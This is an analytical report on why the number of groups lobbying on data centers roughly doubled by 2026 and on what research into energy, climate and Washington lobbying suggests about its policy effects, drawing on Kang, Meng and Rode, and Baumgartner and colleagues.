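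Many of the clearest signs of political danger came too late to explain the spring filings. By August, every congressional and gubernatorial ad that mentioned data centers was against them, according to ad tracker AdImpact's figures, cited by Axios. In November, voters in at least 38 jurisdictions chose to limit or ban data centers, Hatfield reports.

Government action is the explanation that best fits the doubling. It explains why the steelmakers joined, why filers began to name bills, and why groups with opposite aims appeared in the same quarter. The growth of data centers explains why so many organizations had something at stake once officials acted, and it better explains the rise before 2025. Public opposition probably led to more proposals in 2026 and made them tougher on the industry, but environmental groups seem to be a small part of the lobbying record.

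The filings only partly support this. The published counts of groups that named the Ratepayer Protection Act, the GRID Act or executive action add up to roughly 85, or somewhat more, even if no group appears in more than one count. That leaves perhaps 100 groups whose reports named other measures or only the general subject, and some of them may have started lobbying for reasons unrelated to any proposal.

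Dates can't show what set off the increase either. POLITICO counted groups in only two quarters, so a newcomer could have started in August 2025 or in May 2026. Lobbyists often hear about a bill weeks before its introduction, so lobbying that begins first may be a response to the bill or the reason it exists. Leech and colleagues describe groups and government as growing together, each affecting the other.

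The three causes also reinforce one another. Tran reports that PJM's market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of a year's increase in the region's power costs to data center demand. Higher power bills angered voters, who put pressure on Congress, and Congress wrote legislation that led steelmakers to lobby. None of this would have happened without the data center industry's growth, but that growth alone might not have brought the steelmakers to Washington.

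Comparing states would be a better test than a national timeline. Some states are getting many new data centers but have passed few laws about them, and others have passed laws before any construction began. If lobbying rose mainly in the states that passed laws, government action would be a stronger explanation than construction. Ohio alone can't be used to separate the two, because it had huge projects and new bills at the same time.

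## Research on what lobbying achieves

Research on earlier lobbying fights suggests that doubling the number of groups lobbying on data centers would affect policy much less than if every new group moved it a little in the same direction, partly because new groups often join opposite sides. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how data center lobbying affects policy, so the closest evidence comes from studies of energy bills, a climate bill and Washington lobbying in general.

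### How a tiny effect can pay for itself

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, found that lobbying by energy companies hardly changes a proposal's chance of becoming law but is still a good investment. Kang studied the Congress of 2007 and 2008 and tracked individual policies, because these can move from bill to bill. One solar tax credit failed as part of an energy bill but became law as part of the financial industry bailout. Something similar happened with data centers in 2026, when the Ratepayer Protection Act stalled but a stricter cost rule passed as part of a permitting law.

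Congress enacted 45 of the 538 energy policies in the study. Kang used lobbying reports to identify which policies each of four industry coalitions lobbied on: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy. Because the reports don't divide a company's spending among policies, Kang built a model to do that. In the model, each coalition knows what a policy is worth to itself and its rivals, and it keeps spending until another dollar of lobbying would bring less than a dollar of expected benefit.

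By this estimate, all the lobbying on a policy changed its chance of passing by an average of 0.054 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.021 to 0.415. Yet the coalitions earned average returns of 137 to 152 percent on what they spent.

A hypothetical case shows how lobbying can rarely change the outcome and still be profitable. A tax credit is worth $500 million to a company and has a 10 percent chance of passing. The company spends $200,000 on lobbying, which raises the chance to 10.1 percent. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the outcome would have been the same without the lobbying. But the extra 0.1 percentage points are worth $500,000, so the company's expected gain after costs is $300,000, a return of 150 percent. Kang's real figures are of similar size. The coal coalition spent an average of about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth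 an estimated $802 million to it.

Companies in the model don't spend far more, despite these returns, because extra money soon loses its effect. Kang's estimates imply that a coalition that doubles its spending on a policy increases its influence by only about 22 percent. In the example, another $200,000 would add about 0.02 percentage points, worth $110,000, so the company would lose money. If a second coalition with the same aim spent that $200,000 instead, it would add about 0.1 points.

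In Kang's model, new participants matter more than bigger budgets, but each participant is a whole industry, so the doubling of groups may matter less than it first appears. Twenty more utilities that want the same thing would mostly enlarge an existing coalition, and opposing groups would cancel some of their influence.

The study's main weakness is that it relies heavily on its model, because Kang could not observe what a policy was worth to a coalition, what the coalition spent on it, or how likely it was to pass without lobbying. The study also takes the list of proposals as given, so it leaves out lobbying that kept an idea from being introduced.

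Kang's method would probably fail to detect the steelmakers' success too. Kang treats different versions of a proposal as one policy if they address the same issue and affect the energy coalitions in the same direction. The versions of the Ratepayer Protection Act with and without the steelmakers' exemption might well count as one policy, even though the exemption was what the steelmakers wanted most.

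### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

A study of a single, much bigger bill found a far larger effect. The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The bill passed the House but failed in the Senate.

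Meng and Rode (2019), in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, first worked out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill. They compared stock prices with the odds in a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass. If the odds rose by 10 points and a company's shares fell by 1 percent more than the stock market did, that implied passage would cost the company about 10 percent of its value. Meng developed this method in an earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, and estimated that the bill would have cost listed companies $150 billion in total, with the biggest losses in carbon-intensive industries.

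Meng and Rode matched these gains and losses with lobbying records. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose from the bill was more effective than lobbying by companies that expected to gain. Using a model of competitive lobbying, they calculated that all the lobbying combined lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. They put the expected cost to society at $60 billion, about 13 percent of the $467 billion in climate damage that the bill would have prevented, according to Skeptical Science's *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*.

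Thirteen points is more than 30 times the largest effect that Kang found for any policy. Some of the gap is unsurprising, because Waxman-Markey affected much of the economy and drew an enormous amount of lobbying money, while Kang's average includes hundreds of proposals that never left committee. The two studies also use different models, which may explain part of the gap.

Meng and Rode studied only one bill, and that bill's failure can't confirm that lobbying lowered its odds of passing by 13 points rather than 3 or 30. The estimate has also changed slightly, and an abstract on Rode's research page gives up to 12 points and $45 billion.

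Kang also found that opponents had more influence than supporters. Opponents spending $3 million could lower a policy's chance of enactment by at most about 1.2 percentage points, while supporters spending the same amount could raise it by at most 0.05. But the difference disappears when Kang uses another formula for how spending affects the odds, so this finding is less secure than the finding that the overall effect is small.

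If opponents do have the advantage, lawmakers can improve a bill's chances by giving some of them less to lose. Meng and Rode suggest choosing carefully which companies get free permits. The exemption for steel mills led the steel institute to drop its objections to the Ratepayer Protection Act. The permitting law may also have passed partly because it paired a binding cost rule with faster construction for data center companies.

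### Why the richer side wins about half the time

Most lobbying concerns subjects other than energy and measures less famous than the Waxman-Markey bill. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. They sampled organizations from lobbying reports and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. The issues ranged from trade with China to obscure matters such as payment rates for social workers in nursing homes.

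The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, sorted everybody involved into sides with a common goal, and followed each issue for four years. They then checked how often the side with more of a particular resource got what it wanted:

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level allies in government, such as committee chairs | 56% | 55 |
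| Recent government officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 40 |
| Members | 53% | 64 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 64 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| High-level allies, such as the White House | 45% | 31 |

None of these differs significantly from a coin toss. Baumgartner and colleagues write that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80 percent of the time, or at least 60 percent. With 64 issues, the 52 percent for lobbying spending has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points, so their data rule out 80 percent but not 60.

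The number of major advocates on a side mattered just as little to its success. The correlation was 0.09 after two years and 0.10 after four, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect relationship. Neither result was statistically significant. This is probably the most direct evidence on what a count of groups can predict, and it suggests that the count predicts very little.

One reason is that lobbying by one side provokes lobbying by the other. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources. Another reason is that rich and poor groups often work together. Telephone companies recruited dozens of citizens' groups to a campaign against a 3 percent tax on phone service. The companies had the money and the groups had public sympathy, but the campaign failed.

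Resources helped somewhat in a statistical model that compared each side with its opponents. A side defending existing policy had a 76 percent chance of success over two years if its resources were relatively weak, and a 94 percent chance if they were strong. For a side that wanted change, the chance rose from 17 to 32 percent. By the fourth year, the advantage from resources had shrunk for sides defending existing policy and disappeared for those that wanted change.

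The authors also write that the wealthier side tends to win when the imbalance is large. That seems right for defenders of existing policy, who won on six of the seven issues where they had a large advantage. But where challengers had a large advantage, policy changed on five of 12 issues, or 42 percent, about the same as the 41 percent for all 98 issues.

The White House mattered much more than money. Existing policy had an 88 percent chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was. When the administration defended existing policy, challengers' chance of success fell from 24 to 6 percent. A national moratorium on data centers would therefore have poor prospects under a president who has ordered faster permits for them, even if the industry had no lobbyists.

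The study measured organizations' total resources instead of what they spent on each issue, a limitation the data center figures share. It is also more than 20 years old. A few groups may also matter much more than the rest. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the positions of an entrenched top tier influence policy even though total spending on the two sides cancels out. Baumgartner and colleagues tested a version of this idea using *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbying groups. Having more of them on a side didn't help, partly because they opposed each other on 17 issues. But the list may not identify the groups that matter most.

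### Groups lobby where they expect a fight

Researchers use such elaborate methods because a simple comparison of lobbying and outcomes can be very misleading. Kang's raw data are a good example:

| Who lobbied on the policy | Share that Congress enacted |
|---|---|
| No coalition | 0% |
| Supporters only | 8.4% |
| Opponents only | 4.4% |
| Both | 13.8% |

In the table, policies that drew lobbying both for and against them passed more often than those that drew only supporters, probably because both sides save their efforts for policies with a real chance of passing. Policies that drew all four coalitions passed 23 percent of the time and all others less than 1 percent, but Kang attributes almost none of that difference to lobbying.

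The Ratepayer Protection Act fits this pattern. It drew heavy lobbying and then passed the House easily, but the committee's chair had made the subject a priority, so lobbyists had good reason to think the bill would advance. Those prospects could explain both the lobbying and the vote.

More lobbying can even be a sign that an industry is losing influence. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025), a theoretical paper, models an industry that lobbies a regulator less as the regulator's plans get closer to what the industry wants. If lobbying is easy for the industry and resisting it is hard for the regulator, the threat of lobbying is enough to get the industry what it wants, and there is no lobbying to disclose. On this theory, the data center industry could have had more influence in spring 2025 than a year later, when far more groups were lobbying.

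In *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024), Leippold, Sautner and Yu found that shares in companies that lobbied heavily against climate policy rose when the Waxman-Markey bill failed. This is good evidence that investors thought the bill would hurt those companies, but it doesn't show that the companies' lobbyists defeated it.

A better test needs a change in political activity that the companies didn't choose. *Power Play*, a study of electric utilities, uses the 2005 repeal of a federal law that had barred them from contributing to campaigns. The repeal made direct contributions legal in 30 states at once, so a later change in how those states regulated utilities is easier to attribute to the contributions. Data center lobbying had no comparable change between 2025 and 2026, when the bills, the industry and public opinion all changed together.

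Differences between states might still help. *State Policy and Lobbying in a Federal System* (Kim, Urpelainen and Yang, 2020) examines utilities' lobbying on renewable energy from 1998 to 2012. Its theory predicts that supportive state policies reduce what both proponents and opponents can gain from federal lobbying. By the same logic, a utility in Ohio, which already has special terms for data centers, should gain less from a federal cost standard than a utility in a state without such terms.

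### Capture or information

Many people think companies use lobbying to capture policy, so that it serves them instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the standard explanation. A regulated company has a lot at stake in a new law and each voter has very little, so the company organizes and voters don't. In the earlier substation example, the data center's owner would pay a lobbyist to save $4 million a year, but hardly any other customer would go to a hearing over $20.

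Other researchers see lobbying mainly as a source of information. Few members of Congress know how a grid operator plans for a site with its own generators, but utilities do. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise. That shortage makes outside information more valuable but also makes its errors and omissions harder to notice.

Kang's results fit both readings, because the model doesn't specify whether lobbyists change votes by offering political help or useful facts. Meng and Rode's results look more like capture, since lobbying made a bill with large public benefits less likely to pass. But they suggest one possible explanation for why companies that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively, which is that companies may differ in how well they gather information about a policy's effects. They didn't have the data to test it.

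Baumgartner and colleagues provide the best evidence against the simplest version of capture, in which the side with the most money gets its way. Business beat labor unions on nine of 11 issues, but its record was only nine to seven against coalitions that included citizens' groups. The researchers warn that past lobbying has shaped existing policy, so an industry may only need to prevent change. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, they argue that lobbyists represent elites so heavily that the balance of power won't shift much unless the mix of groups changes.

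*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether lobbying gives officials information. The researchers counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

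This is awkward for companies that present themselves as suppliers of evidence. It also counts against one form of regulatory capture, in which an industry overwhelms regulators with technical material. But citations are a poor measure of what a company knows. An internal forecast, like the one Exelon gave FERC, may not add to a citation count even if it is the most useful evidence in the file.

Researchers disagree about how much public comments change federal rules. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. But they also cite research that found well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

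A result can also favor an industry without capture. Martin and Peskoe, in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, argue that utilities are making the public pay for discounted rates for data centers. Part of the problem, according to the Salata Institute's *How you subsidize big tech with your electricity bill*, is that FERC divides the cost of a regional transmission line among utilities, and state commissions then apply their own formulas to each utility's share. An old formula can charge households for a line built mainly for data centers even if nobody lobbied for that result. Utilities may still lobby to keep the formula, and that would be much closer to capture.

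In their letter to the House committee, the steelmakers gave members a practical reason to reconsider a definition and asked for an exemption that could save steel companies a great deal of money. The letter was useful information if the committee hadn't realized that its bill covered steel mills, but if the committee had meant to cover them and then agreed to exempt them, that would look more like capture.
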